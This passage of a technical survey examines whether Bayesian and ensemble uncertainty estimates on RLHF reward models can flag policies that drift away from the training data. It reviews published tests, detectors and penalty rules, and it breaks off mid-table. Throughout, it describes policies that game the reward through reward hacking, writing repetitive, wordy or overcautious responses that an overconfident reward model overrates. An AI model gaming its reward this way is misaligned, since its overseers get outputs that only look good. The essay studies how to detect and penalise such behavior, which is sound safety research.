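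Memory and computing time are another concern. Laplace-LoRA adds little memory during fine-tuning, but Samplawski and colleagues found that its memory use during prediction grew much faster with model size than any other method's. Most of the others process their weight samples one at a time, so they need about as much memory as a single adapter but take longer. Lin and colleagues estimated that Laplace-LoRA's predictions took 4.4 times as long as ordinary ones, compared with 2.8 times for Bayesian-LoRA with four samples. In reinforcement learning, every response scored would require this extra computation.

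### Shifts that nobody optimized

The language-model tests all use questions with a few fixed answers, one of them correct. They mostly report accuracy and the quality of predicted probabilities, and none checks how often a true value falls inside an epistemic interval. A reward model has to score long, open-ended responses whose true quality varies by degree, so a method that did well on all these tests would still need a coverage test against gold rewards.

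How researchers created the shifts matters more. They chose law questions, circuit diagrams or noisy scans without looking for inputs that the particular model would get wrong. Random noise makes a scan harder to read, but it isn't chosen to make the model as confident as possible in a false answer. Active learning does use the model's outputs to choose data, but it selects questions the model is unsure about. Training instead moves a policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, the reward model's errors on them are independent, and each response has a 5 percent chance that its true reward falls below its predicted interval. The highest-scoring response will then have a true reward below its interval more than 99 percent of the time, even though the intervals contain the true reward for 90 percent of the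 responses.

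## Why a posterior can stay confident far from its training data

Error bars can be too narrow far from the training data even when nobody is optimizing against them. Some of the causes lie in how engineers approximate the posterior, and others would remain even with the exact posterior.

### Confidence along a ray

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input z into max(0, z). Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is a straight-line function within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied what happens when one multiplies an input by a growing number α. Beyond some point the input never leaves its region again, so the gap between the scores of two answers becomes

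gap = αm + c,

where m and c are constants. Unless m is exactly zero, the gap grows without limit and confidence approaches 100 percent. Temperature scaling replaces m with m/T, which only delays this. As a remedy, Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to be unsure about random noise, including the nearby images on which each classifier was most confident. This also lowered confidence on some unrelated sets of real images.

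A Gaussian over the weights limits the problem, as Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for classifiers with two classes. The standard deviation of the gap also grows in proportion to α, so the softened gap that determines the predicted preference levels off:

αm / √(1 + πα²s²/8) → m / (s√(π/8)),

where s is the standard deviation per unit of α. The result holds even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

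The limit can still be high. In the two-feature reward model, moving outward through the specific response at (1, 0) gives m = 0.95 and s = 0.22, so the chance that a response in that direction beats a plain one levels off at 99.9 percent. Moving outward through the table-filled response at (1, 3) gives a limit of 62 percent. The Gaussian lowers confidence in the direction that the comparisons never tested but has little effect in the one they did, however far the policy moves. More data of the same kind would reduce s and push the first limit closer to 100 percent.

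The experimental results were also mixed. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on random noise scaled up by a factor of 100. A last-layer Laplace approximation reduced average confidence from 98.9 to 50.6 percent. With ten classes of handwritten digits, where the theorem does not apply, the same approximation left confidence on scaled-up noise at 99.9 percent, while KFAC over all layers reduced it to 55.6 percent. Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior variance using noise images as examples of unfamiliar data, so testing on noise favored their method.

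In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same team explained the remaining overconfidence. The variance of a network with finitely many ReLU features grows like α², which is only enough to offset the growth of the gap. They added a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance grows like α³, so the softened gap shrinks toward zero and the prediction approaches an even split. Developers can add this term to a trained network without changing its average output, and it has almost no effect near the training data.

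It's less clear how much of this applies to language models. A response is a string of tokens, so it can't be multiplied by 100, and language models rescale their activations to a standard size at many points. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalization keeps the average output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded on every input. That should prevent runaway rewards, but the theory also bounds the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖². The Laplace error bar is at most ‖g‖/√λ, so it can't keep growing with distance either.

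### Feature collapse

With a Bayesian last layer, the predictive variance depends on a response only through its features z. If the network gives a bad response the same features as a good one, which is called feature collapse, the two get identical error bars.

Suppose that feature two measures repetition instead of tables. The two responses in each of the 100 training pairs were equally repetitive, so H is still diag(21, 1). The policy now produces a response that repeats a few words about compliance and integrity. If the network encodes the repetition, the response is at (1, 3) and gets a wide error bar. But the network may instead treat every repeated phrase as further detail and encode the response as (4, 0).

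| Encoding of the repetitive response | Reward | Standard deviation | Chance of beating a plain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), repetition visible | 0.95 | 3.0 | 61% |
| (4, 0), repetition read as detail | 3.8 | 0.87 | 97% |
| (1, 0), same as a good response | 0.95 | 0.22 | 72% |

In the second row, the standard deviation falls from 3.0 to 0.87 while the reward quadruples. Neither the comparisons nor the posterior has changed. A better approximation to the posterior over these two weights would not help, because the information about repetition is lost before the last layer.

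Training can cause this loss. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) argues that when a network feeds its features into a Gaussian process and the two are trained together, the usual objective, a data-fit term plus a complexity penalty, directly encourages collapse. It proposes constraining the feature extractor, much as SNGP does to preserve distances. A posterior that includes earlier layers may also help, because two responses with the same final features can still have different gradients with respect to earlier weights.

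Failures can also occur without collapse. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. Generated and real videos were almost perfectly separate in the features that enter the reward head, with only 1.3 percent of each video's nearest neighbors coming from the other group. Real videos were ordered by reward along one direction. Generated videos lay beyond the high-scoring real videos in that direction, where the reward model had no training data, and all received high rewards. A distance-based detector could have flagged them, but a linear head would extrapolate, as it does from (1, 0) to (4, 0).

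Distance in feature space and uncertainty can also move in opposite directions. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained on preferences with penalties of different strengths for diverging from a reference policy. Stronger penalties produced responses closer to the average features of the reward model's training data, but the members of a reward-model ensemble disagreed more on those responses. However, the paper measured distance by the angle between feature vectors, which is zero for (1, 0) and (4, 0), so the measure would miss the extrapolation that *CoRe* describes.

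### When more faithful sampling does worse

Sampling the posterior more accurately does not always help far from the training data, which suggests that approximation is not the main problem. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs enormous computation but can draw weights from close to the exact posterior. In an experiment they cite, the average of the sampled networks' predictions beat an ordinary network by about 5 percentage points on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, the average was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the ordinary network.

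"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" uses the example of handwritten digit images whose corner pixels are always black, with the value zero, in the training data. The first-layer weights on those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they have no effect on the likelihood and their posterior equals their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights toward zero, but a posterior sample gives them random values from the prior. If noise lights up the corners at test time, it has little effect on the ordinary network but adds random amounts to the hidden units of each sampled network.

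The argument applies to any linear combination of inputs that is constant across the training data. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed that sampled weights followed the prior along directions in which the training images hardly varied. Noise along those directions hurt the Bayesian average but not the ordinary network.

In a linear model, untested weights widen the error bar but leave the average prediction alone, which is what we want from a drift alarm. A nonlinear layer can change the average as well. Suppose a hidden unit computes

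max(0, specificity + w · tables),

where w has a standard normal prior and no training response contained tables. For the response at (1, 3), ordinary training sets w to zero and the unit outputs 1. Averaged over the posterior, it outputs about 1.76, because the ReLU cuts off large negative values but not large positive ones. If the reward increases with this unit, averaging over sampled weights raises the reward for tables even though no comparison ever favored them. The linearized Laplace approximation avoids this shift because its mean is the ordinary reward.

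Approximations that take less compute were often more accurate under the shift. On digits with added Gaussian noise, accuracy was 43 percent with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 63 percent with a variational method that treats weights as independent, and 71 percent with ordinary training. Ensembles, SWAG and dropout stay close to ordinarily trained solutions, in which untested weights are near zero. But in the two-feature model, this also prevents SWAG and dropout from giving tables a wider error bar. Izmailov and colleagues note that accuracy and detection need not conflict, since earlier work found that ensembles improved on ordinary networks at both.

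Their remedy is a prior called EmpCov, which gives the first-layer weights the covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. The prior variance is therefore close to zero along directions in which the training inputs never varied. With a convolutional network, EmpCov raised accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. It did little for changes in brightness or for fog, which shift the average pixel value.

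This remedy could harm drift detection. If we apply the same idea to the two-feature model and reduce the prior variance of the weight on tables from 1 to 0.0001, the standard deviation at (1, 3) falls from 3.0 to 0.22. That equals the value at (1, 0), so the alarm no longer responds to tables. A prior that assumes untested features don't matter makes predictions more stable, but it also removes the uncertainty that would show when those features appear.

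### The prior over functions

A prior over a network's weights also defines a prior over functions, because each setting of the weights determines a function from inputs to outputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that the prior over functions determines whether uncertainty increases away from the data. They imagine a model with only two possible functions, which disagree on every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no uncertainty remains on any input, even those unlike anything in the training set.

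Suppose a reward model's prior allows only two rules, that more detail is always better or that it is always worse. After a few hundred comparisons of short answers, the posterior would be certain which rule is right, and so it would be certain about 10,000-word answers too. Bayes' rule would have been applied correctly, but the prior left out the possibility that detail helps only up to a point.

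A Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the distance-based kind that SNGP approximates, starts with equal variance everywhere, and its variance falls only near training points. D'Angelo and Henning show that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, by contrast, the prior variance changes from input to input, and the covariance between two outputs doesn't clearly track the distance between their inputs. Inference is exact in these networks, so approximation can't be the cause of this behavior. In an earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe report consistent behavior in finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

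In one test on handwritten digits, the infinitely wide network had higher uncertainty on a real test digit than on a picture of clothing. The evidence comes from small problems, and D'Angelo and Henning caution that even the RBF kernel's link to data density probably weakens as input dimensions increase.

Choosing the prior for good predictions can make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function twice, once with an RBF prior and once with a prior restricted to periodic functions. The periodic prior gave about half the test error and a higher marginal likelihood, the quantity developers often maximize to choose λ. But the posterior's uncertainty stayed low far from the data, because every function the prior allowed repeats the same pattern everywhere.

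Low uncertainty far from the training data is a failure only if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the pattern in the training data really does continue, the model is still inside its region of competence and an alarm would be a false positive. The danger is that the uncertainty would be just as low if the pattern stopped, and data from inside the original range can't distinguish the two cases.

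Developers can choose network components that behave more like an RBF kernel, or specify how the function should vary on a chosen set of inputs, which requires them to anticipate what the policy will write. D'Angelo and Henning also suggest testing a posterior by generating inputs on which its uncertainty is low and checking whether they resemble the training data. If this search found repetitive nonsense to which a reward model assigned a narrow error bar, it would reveal misplaced confidence without requiring developers to list every possible kind of drift.

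### Becoming certain of the wrong reward

If a regression model cannot represent the true function, more data cannot fix that. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates around the closest function the model can represent. For a linear model with k fixed features and n observations, *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks* (2022) proves that the posterior narrows around that function at a rate of √(k/n). Four times as much data therefore roughly halves the posterior's spread but does not move its center closer to the truth. A reward model with a linear last layer has the same structure, although it learns from comparisons instead of numerical targets.

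A bias shared by the labelers has a similar effect. Suppose tables do not affect the gold reward, but labelers choose the response with more tables 73 percent of the time. The comparisons now test tables directly, and the responses in each pair differ only by one unit of that feature.

| Comparisons | Estimated weight on tables | Standard deviation | Weight under the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
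| 100 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |

The estimate starts about four standard deviations from the gold value and ends about 44 away. The posterior has correctly learned what the labelers choose, so its variance does not show that their choices differ from the gold reward. The error is in the likelihood, which models each choice as a noisy measurement of that reward.

In an example from the robotics paper *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a person buys a product in flashy packaging because they have no effective way to judge a cheaper alternative on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this infers that the person values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot becomes highly confident in the opposite of the true reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in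 the assumed human behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward. It also gives conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. In its experiments, better human models consistently led to better inferred rewards.

According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), misspecification can also put the actual coverage of a Bayesian interval arbitrarily far from its stated level. To compensate, generalized Bayesian methods raise the likelihood to a power, usually below one, which gives the data less weight. In the example of biased labelers, a power of 0.01 would bring the standard deviation for 10,000 comparisons back to 0.22, but the estimate would still be more than four standard deviations from the gold value.

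Even a flexible network can have this problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on data from a curve with a steep, difficult section. The networks could have represented the curve, but regularization made them all miss the steep section in the same way. Because they agreed there, epistemic uncertainty was low, and the error appeared as aleatoric uncertainty, as if the data were noisy. An alarm based only on epistemic uncertainty would miss such a region, and developers might mistake the reward model's error for disagreement among labelers.

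*DEUP* (2021) proposes predicting a model's total error directly instead of inferring it from the spread of a posterior. This can capture bias as well as variance, but the error predictor must be trained on examples of those errors. For a reward model, that means collecting new judgments of the policy's responses. If the same labelers provide them, their shared preference for tables will still not show up as an error.

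### The weights that LoRA leaves fixed

A Bayesian LoRA method averages predictions over possible adapters while keeping the pretrained weights W₀ fixed. An adapter can vary the full weight matrix only in a limited set of ways, so Samplawski and colleagues go too far when they write that this approach still captures uncertainty in the full weight space.

In BLoB, for example, every random change to the layer's output passes through the fixed matrix B. At rank 8 with 4,096 outputs, the changes lie in at most eight directions, so at least 4,088 get no uncertainty from that layer's adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026) also keeps B fixed and makes the noise on each entry of A proportional to the entry's size. This kind of noise, applied directly to the two-feature model, would leave the weight on tables at exactly zero, so tables would not widen the error bar.

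The adapter posterior does not include uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose most of the model's pretraining text dates from Jacob Zuma's presidency, and its frozen weights W₀ represent Zuma as the current South African president. The comparisons used to train the adapter never mention South Africa. Every sampled adapter starts from this outdated association, so all of them may prefer the answer naming Zuma. The posterior can still be wide if the reward for this answer happens to be sensitive to the adapter's weights, but that width does not reflect the possibility that W₀ is wrong.

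A posterior over the adapter can still be useful under shift. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Bayesian-LoRA had the best accuracy on five of six shifted datasets. But every method in that comparison adapted a fixed pretrained model, so the result is little evidence of how much uncertainty the frozen weights should have contributed.

Developers could treat some of the pretrained weights as uncertain too, but this would make the posterior much larger. They would also need a prior or data showing how far those weights might vary, and preference comparisons provide little information about facts they don't cover. Using several separately pretrained models would represent more of this uncertainty, although models trained on similar text can still make the same mistake.

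## Tests of uncertainty estimates on reward models

One of the earliest tests of uncertainty estimates on language reward models suggests that starting all members of an ensemble from the same pretrained model can make their disagreement a poor guide to error.

### Disagreement as a guide to error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built each ensemble member from the same small version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They gave each member a new random output layer, then fine-tuned all of the member's weights on its own random half of the training data, which consisted of people's comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts.

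The ensemble was first tested on active learning. It repeatedly selected, from 16 random comparisons, the one on which its members disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labels. Over five training runs, accuracy did not rise significantly faster than with random selection, even though disagreement is supposed to show where more data would help.

That result is ambiguous, because no selection method can help if all the comparisons are about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second test in which they knew the right answers. They trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its predicted preferences as the truth, and drew artificial labels from it to train a new ensemble on part of the data. For each comparison, they measured the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities and the ensemble's error, defined as the KL divergence between its prediction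 and the true preference.

The rank correlation between variance and error was at most 0.36. Under a Gaussian model, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with higher variance also has the larger error about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Adding ensemble members or using a larger model helped only modestly.

The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so a developer who checked only predicted probabilities would have noticed nothing wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. A reward model can learn from few comparisons because it stays close to its pretrained model, so they expect a trade-off between learning efficiently and estimating uncertainty. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead, which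 would address the problem and also test their explanation.

Their measure of disagreement compares predicted probabilities, so it can understate differences in reward. Suppose two members score response A 4 and 8 points above response B. Their predicted probabilities that A is better are 98.2 and 99.97 percent, less than 2 percentage points apart. Two members that give A leads of 0 and 1 point predict 50 and 73 percent, a gap 13 times as wide, although their leads differ by one point instead of four. The measure is reasonable for choosing which pair to label, but a policy is trained on the size of the reward, so the four-point disagreement matters more for training.

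### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, looked at a single ordinary reward model under shift. They took an open model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of English summary comparisons like those in its training data. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. These are averages over the three languages:

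| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the responses hurt the reward model's performance much more than translating the prompts did. This is a problem for RLHF, where the prompts usually stay the same and the responses drift.

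If we assume that all of the model's calibration error was overconfidence, we can estimate its average confidence at about 87 percent on the English data, 81 percent with translated prompts and 86 percent with translated responses. Translating the prompts lowered confidence by six points and accuracy by two, while translating the responses lowered confidence by one point and accuracy by almost seven. A drift alarm based on confidence would have reacted mainly to the translated prompts, which reduced accuracy less.

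In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the responses with increasing probability. At first accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. Then confidence dropped sharply too, and calibration on heavily garbled responses ended up better than on the originals. This improvement is not very encouraging because, as the researchers acknowledge, there may be no right answer when both summaries are nonsense. A model that gives both summaries about equal odds in every such comparison will then have a low ECE. Policies under optimization usually remain fluent for a long time, so the mildly shifted responses, where the model was overconfident, are more relevant.

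LeVine and colleagues also tested a detector that needs nothing but the two rewards, called the energy score:

S = −log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

A higher score means the pair looks less familiar. The detector's AUROC was 0.73 for telling translated responses from English ones, 0.63 for translated prompts, and 0.77 when both were translated.

Raising both rewards in a pair by five points lowers this score by five, which makes the pair look more familiar. A policy trained to produce high rewards will therefore seem to approach the training data while drifting away from it. The repetitive answer about compliance and integrity, which the proxy rated highly, would have looked very familiar. The score also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards.

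### Four methods side by side

*RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods on reward models. It covers an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, and the Bayesian linear head. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a set from Skywork (77,000), and a set used for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). All tests used RewardBench, whose data came from a different source than the training data.

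Each method started from a pretrained model in either the Qwen3 or the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The Qwen3 models were Alibaba's general-purpose models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA ensemble and dropout needed more computation, so the comparison includes them only for models with up to 4 billion parameters.

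Each method gives every response a reward interval, and *RewardUQ* calls a comparison confident if the two intervals don't overlap. It ranks methods by

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong comparisons, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. The score rises when a method is confident about right comparisons and falls when it is confident about wrong ones.

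The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both head-based methods did well with the Skywork models but poorly with general-purpose Qwen3, where the LoRA ensemble and dropout beat them. Gains shrank as model size increased, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

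The importance of the starting model fits what we know about feature collapse, since a model tuned on 26 million comparisons should supply better features. It also makes the error bars harder to interpret, because the Hessian of the Bayesian head is computed only from the new comparisons. It excludes the 26 million used to tune the starting model, which is over 400 times as many as in UltraFeedback.

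For the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, ECE was below 0.1 and bound error below 0.01. Across all settings, ECE was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, though bound error spiked sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. To choose training settings, *RewardUQ* had required an ECE below 0.05 and a bound error below 0.01 on UltraFeedback's own validation data. Calibration selected on one dataset therefore carried over reasonably well to another.

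The bound error is a weak test of the intervals, though. It groups comparisons by the upper bound on the probability that A wins and averages the amount by which A's observed win rate exceeds that bound:

bound error = Σ (share of comparisons in the group) · max(observed win rate − upper bound, 0).

The bound error does not penalize intervals that are too wide. An interval from 0 to 100 percent for every comparison would have a bound error of zero, because no win rate can exceed 100 percent. The measure can also miss intervals that are too narrow. Intervals of zero width have no bound error if the predicted probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Otherwise, their bound error is half the ECE, because the test includes every pair in both orders. A reward model with an ECE of 0.015 and no uncertainty estimate would therefore pass the threshold of 0.01.

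The ranking score does penalize intervals that are so wide that they always overlap, but it can favor having no uncertainty estimate. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right. One method is confident about 400 of the right comparisons and 40 of the wrong ones, so its confident judgments are right 91 percent of the time and the others 71 percent. That is useful information, and it earns a score of

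400/840 − 40/360 = 0.37.

Shrinking every interval to zero makes all 1,000 judgments confident, and the score becomes

800/840 − 200/360 = 0.40.

The version with no information about its errors ranks higher. The winning methods in *RewardUQ* may still have been informative, but their scores alone don't show how well they separate right judgments from wrong ones. AUROC would have been easier to interpret.

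The widths of the intervals are also partly a matter of choice. *RewardUQ* extends them two standard deviations on each side for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. If the Bayesian posterior were right, an interval that narrow would contain the true reward only 38 percent of the time. However, combining the two responses' separate intervals widens the range of probabilities. A low bound error after both adjustments is therefore weak evidence that the posterior's own variance was correct.

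None of the tests involved a policy optimized against the reward models. The paper justifies this as a way to study uncertainty without the complications of reinforcement learning, which is sensible for a first comparison. But the tests have the same gap as the classifier tests, because RewardBench's responses were not chosen for scoring highly under these reward models.

### Calibration on the policy's own answers

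The test that comes closest to what a drift alarm needs is about something else. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, wanted a reward for mathematics problems that works without an answer key. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model, built by their company FuturixAI, that reads a solution and gives the probability p that its final answer is correct. They average p over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect" and then adjust it:

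reward = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b on 1,024 labeled answers written by four other language models, then kept both values fixed. They used the reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with 256 answers per step. They also checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key, which was not used in training, to measure how often the reward was right as the policy changed.

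Over the whole run, the reward had an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.956. They also trained a second policy with a more conventional judge, which used the same underlying language model but took p from its next-word probabilities. That judge had an ECE of 0.141 and an AUROC of 0.943. Each judge scored the policy it had trained, so the two sets of answers differed, but the difference in calibration is large.

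A pooled AUROC can be high merely because a judge distinguishes easy problems from hard ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked how judges ranked eight answers to the same problem. When exactly one answer was correct, their judge gave it the highest reward 59 percent of the time and the conventional judge did so 52 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. On MATH500, a standard set of test problems, that accuracy rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, about the same as with the answer key. Since there was no overoptimization in the run, it doesn't show whether the judge's calibration would have been a warning sign. The run lasted only 100 steps, the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and the experiment used a single random seed.

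In a second run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy of the policy on the 1,758 problems that the original had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The average reward was 0.28 while the true accuracy was 0.17, and ECE rose to 0.11. The judge's probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.89, but they had become too high.

They attribute this to fitting a and b on problems of mixed difficulty, and the direction of the errors supports that explanation. About 36 percent of the answers used for fitting were correct. The rewards were a little too low in the main run, where the share was probably much higher, and too high on the hard problems, where it was 17 percent. The fixed adjustment seems to have pulled the rewards toward the share it was fitted on. A judge's calibration can therefore worsen when the policy improves or the prompts get harder,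 even if the judge is as competent as before.

Fresh labels can correct some of this. In a separate test without reinforcement learning, Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the adjustment fitted on mathematics to programming answers, and ECE was 0.142. Refitting the adjustment on 100 labeled programming answers reduced ECE to 0.090.

The judge outputs a single probability, not a distribution over weights, so it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The same design would still work for a reward model with a posterior over its weights. Developers would train a policy against that model, measure the coverage and AUROC of its error bars at every step, and check whether the error bars fail before, during or after the peak in gold reward. Training would have to continue past that peak. Math problems with an answer key are convenient for measuring discrimination, but testing coverage requires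 a gold reward that varies by degree.

### Distance from the starting policy

A posterior over the reward model's weights should also be compared with detectors that ignore the weights and look only at where a response lies among the model's features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a small random vector before computing its reward. Training favors vectors that predict the human preference and penalizes any other information they carry about the response, with the aim of discarding features such as length that merely correlate with being preferred.

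The detector compares a response's vector s with those of responses from the starting policy, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance along each direction in units of the usual variation in that direction. If the starting policy's vectors are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per vector entry, which gives each response a p-value. The Mahalanobis outlier proportion is the share of the current policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. It should be about 1 percent if the policy has not changed.

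The Mahalanobis distance resembles the Laplace variance of a Bayesian linear head, s² = zᵀH⁻¹z. Both grow fastest in directions where the reference data hardly vary, but they use different reference data. The Laplace variance uses the reward model's training comparisons and shrinks as they accumulate. The Mahalanobis distance uses only the starting policy's responses, so it does not reflect how well anyone has tested the rewards of those responses.

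In the two-feature reward model, suppose that the starting policy's responses average (1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in specificity and 0.1 in tables. The response at (1, 3) has D² = 900 and is an extreme outlier. The very specific response at (4, 0) has D² = 9 and a p-value of 0.011, so it narrowly avoids being flagged as an outlier. An excellent answer that uses tables is as much of an outlier as a terrible one that does. A repetitive answer that the network encodes as (1, 0) has a distance of zero.

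Miao and colleagues tested the detector on policies built from four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 15 datasets. They had GPT-4 mark responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive. Hacked responses lay much farther from the starting policy's responses than normal ones did. The trained policies' normal responses stayed close, which shows that a policy could change without triggering the detector. Euclidean and cosine distance didn't separate hacked from normal responses.

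During training against a standard reward model, the outlier proportion stayed low at first and then climbed steeply. Late in these runs, GPT-4 also preferred the starting policy's responses to the trained policy's more often than before. The detector used InfoRM's features even when a different reward model supplied the reward, so it worked as an outside monitor.

The detector did not work with a standard reward model's features, where outliers were often normal responses. Developers who already have a reward model would therefore have to train InfoRM as well to use the detector, whereas they could add a Laplace posterior to their existing model.

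There are reasons to discount the results somewhat. GPT-4 checked for a short list of conspicuous faults, so it would have counted a fluent answer with a subtle error as normal. Before the test, Miao and colleagues removed the starting policy's more extreme responses to make the rest look Gaussian. This shrinks Σ and increases every distance, so the false-alarm rate may exceed the nominal 1 percent. They compared InfoRM with ensembles only as sources of reward, so it is unclear whether ensemble disagreement would have detected the same hacked responses, or detected them earlier.

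### Distance and disagreement in opposite directions

*Pessimism's Paradox*, from June 2026, found that distance and disagreement moved in opposite directions, so developers can't always rely on whichever takes less computation. It trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter policy on preferences, each with a different penalty for departing from a reference model (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). It then trained each copy further on grade-school mathematics problems, against an ensemble of three small reward models.

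The average cosine distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163 as the penalty increased, while the ensemble's standard deviation rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. The paper also reports that policies with stronger penalties hacked the reward more, with damage scores of 31, 43 and 146. It proposes that a strong penalty makes responses less varied and concentrates them where the ensemble's predictions differ.

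This evidence is thin because three conditions can fall in only six orders, so a perfect ordering in one particular direction happens by chance one time in six. Yet the paper reports a p-value below 0.05, which a rank test on three points can't produce. It also finds perfect orderings in several measures, but these aren't independent confirmations because they all describe the same three policies.

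The two trends may not concern the same responses. *Pessimism's Paradox* measured distance before the final stage of training, but its disagreement figures come from the results of that stage. The trends would be consistent if the policy started close to the reward models' training data and moved away from it as the ensemble's disagreement grew.

The damage score has a more serious problem. It divides proxy reward and true accuracy each by the size of its initial value, subtracts accuracy from reward, and adds up the gap wherever it is positive. The gap was mostly negative, which by the paper's own definition means that accuracy had improved more than proxy reward, each relative to its starting value. The paper instead describes this as the proxy overestimating performance.

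In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the formula divided by a number close to zero. The formula adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to the initial value to avoid dividing by zero. If no answers in the first batch were correct, a later accuracy of 36 percent would produce a gap of about −3 million. After such a start, any step where the policy got an answer right would add nothing to the run's damage score, so the low score may reflect an unlucky first batch rather than an absence of hacking.

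The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. The three policies' outputs were about equally varied, as measured by entropy, before the final stage, and those of the policy with the strongest penalty became slightly more varied during it. The correlation between disagreement and hacking within each run would have been the most useful result for a drift alarm, but the paper describes it only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Distance and disagreement measure different things, so one may well rise when the other does not. Finding out which gives the better warning would require computing both for the same responses and checking them against the gold reward.

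## Lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain

The most direct way to use an error bar is to subtract it from the reward. A high-scoring response with little support from the comparisons can then receive a lower reward than one with a slightly lower score and better support. Unlike an alarm, this penalty applies to every response, and nobody has to decide when to stop training.

### Three penalty rules

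Let μ be the average reward that the posterior gives a response, and s its standard deviation. Most published penalties follow one of these rules:

standard deviation rule: μ − k·s

variance rule: μ − k·s²

minimum rule: the lowest score that any ensemble member gives the response.

The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum rule needs no constant, but it needs several separate scores. The first two rules, with k = 1, give the following results for the two-feature reward model, whose training responses never differed in their use of tables.

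| Response | Reward | Standard deviation rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
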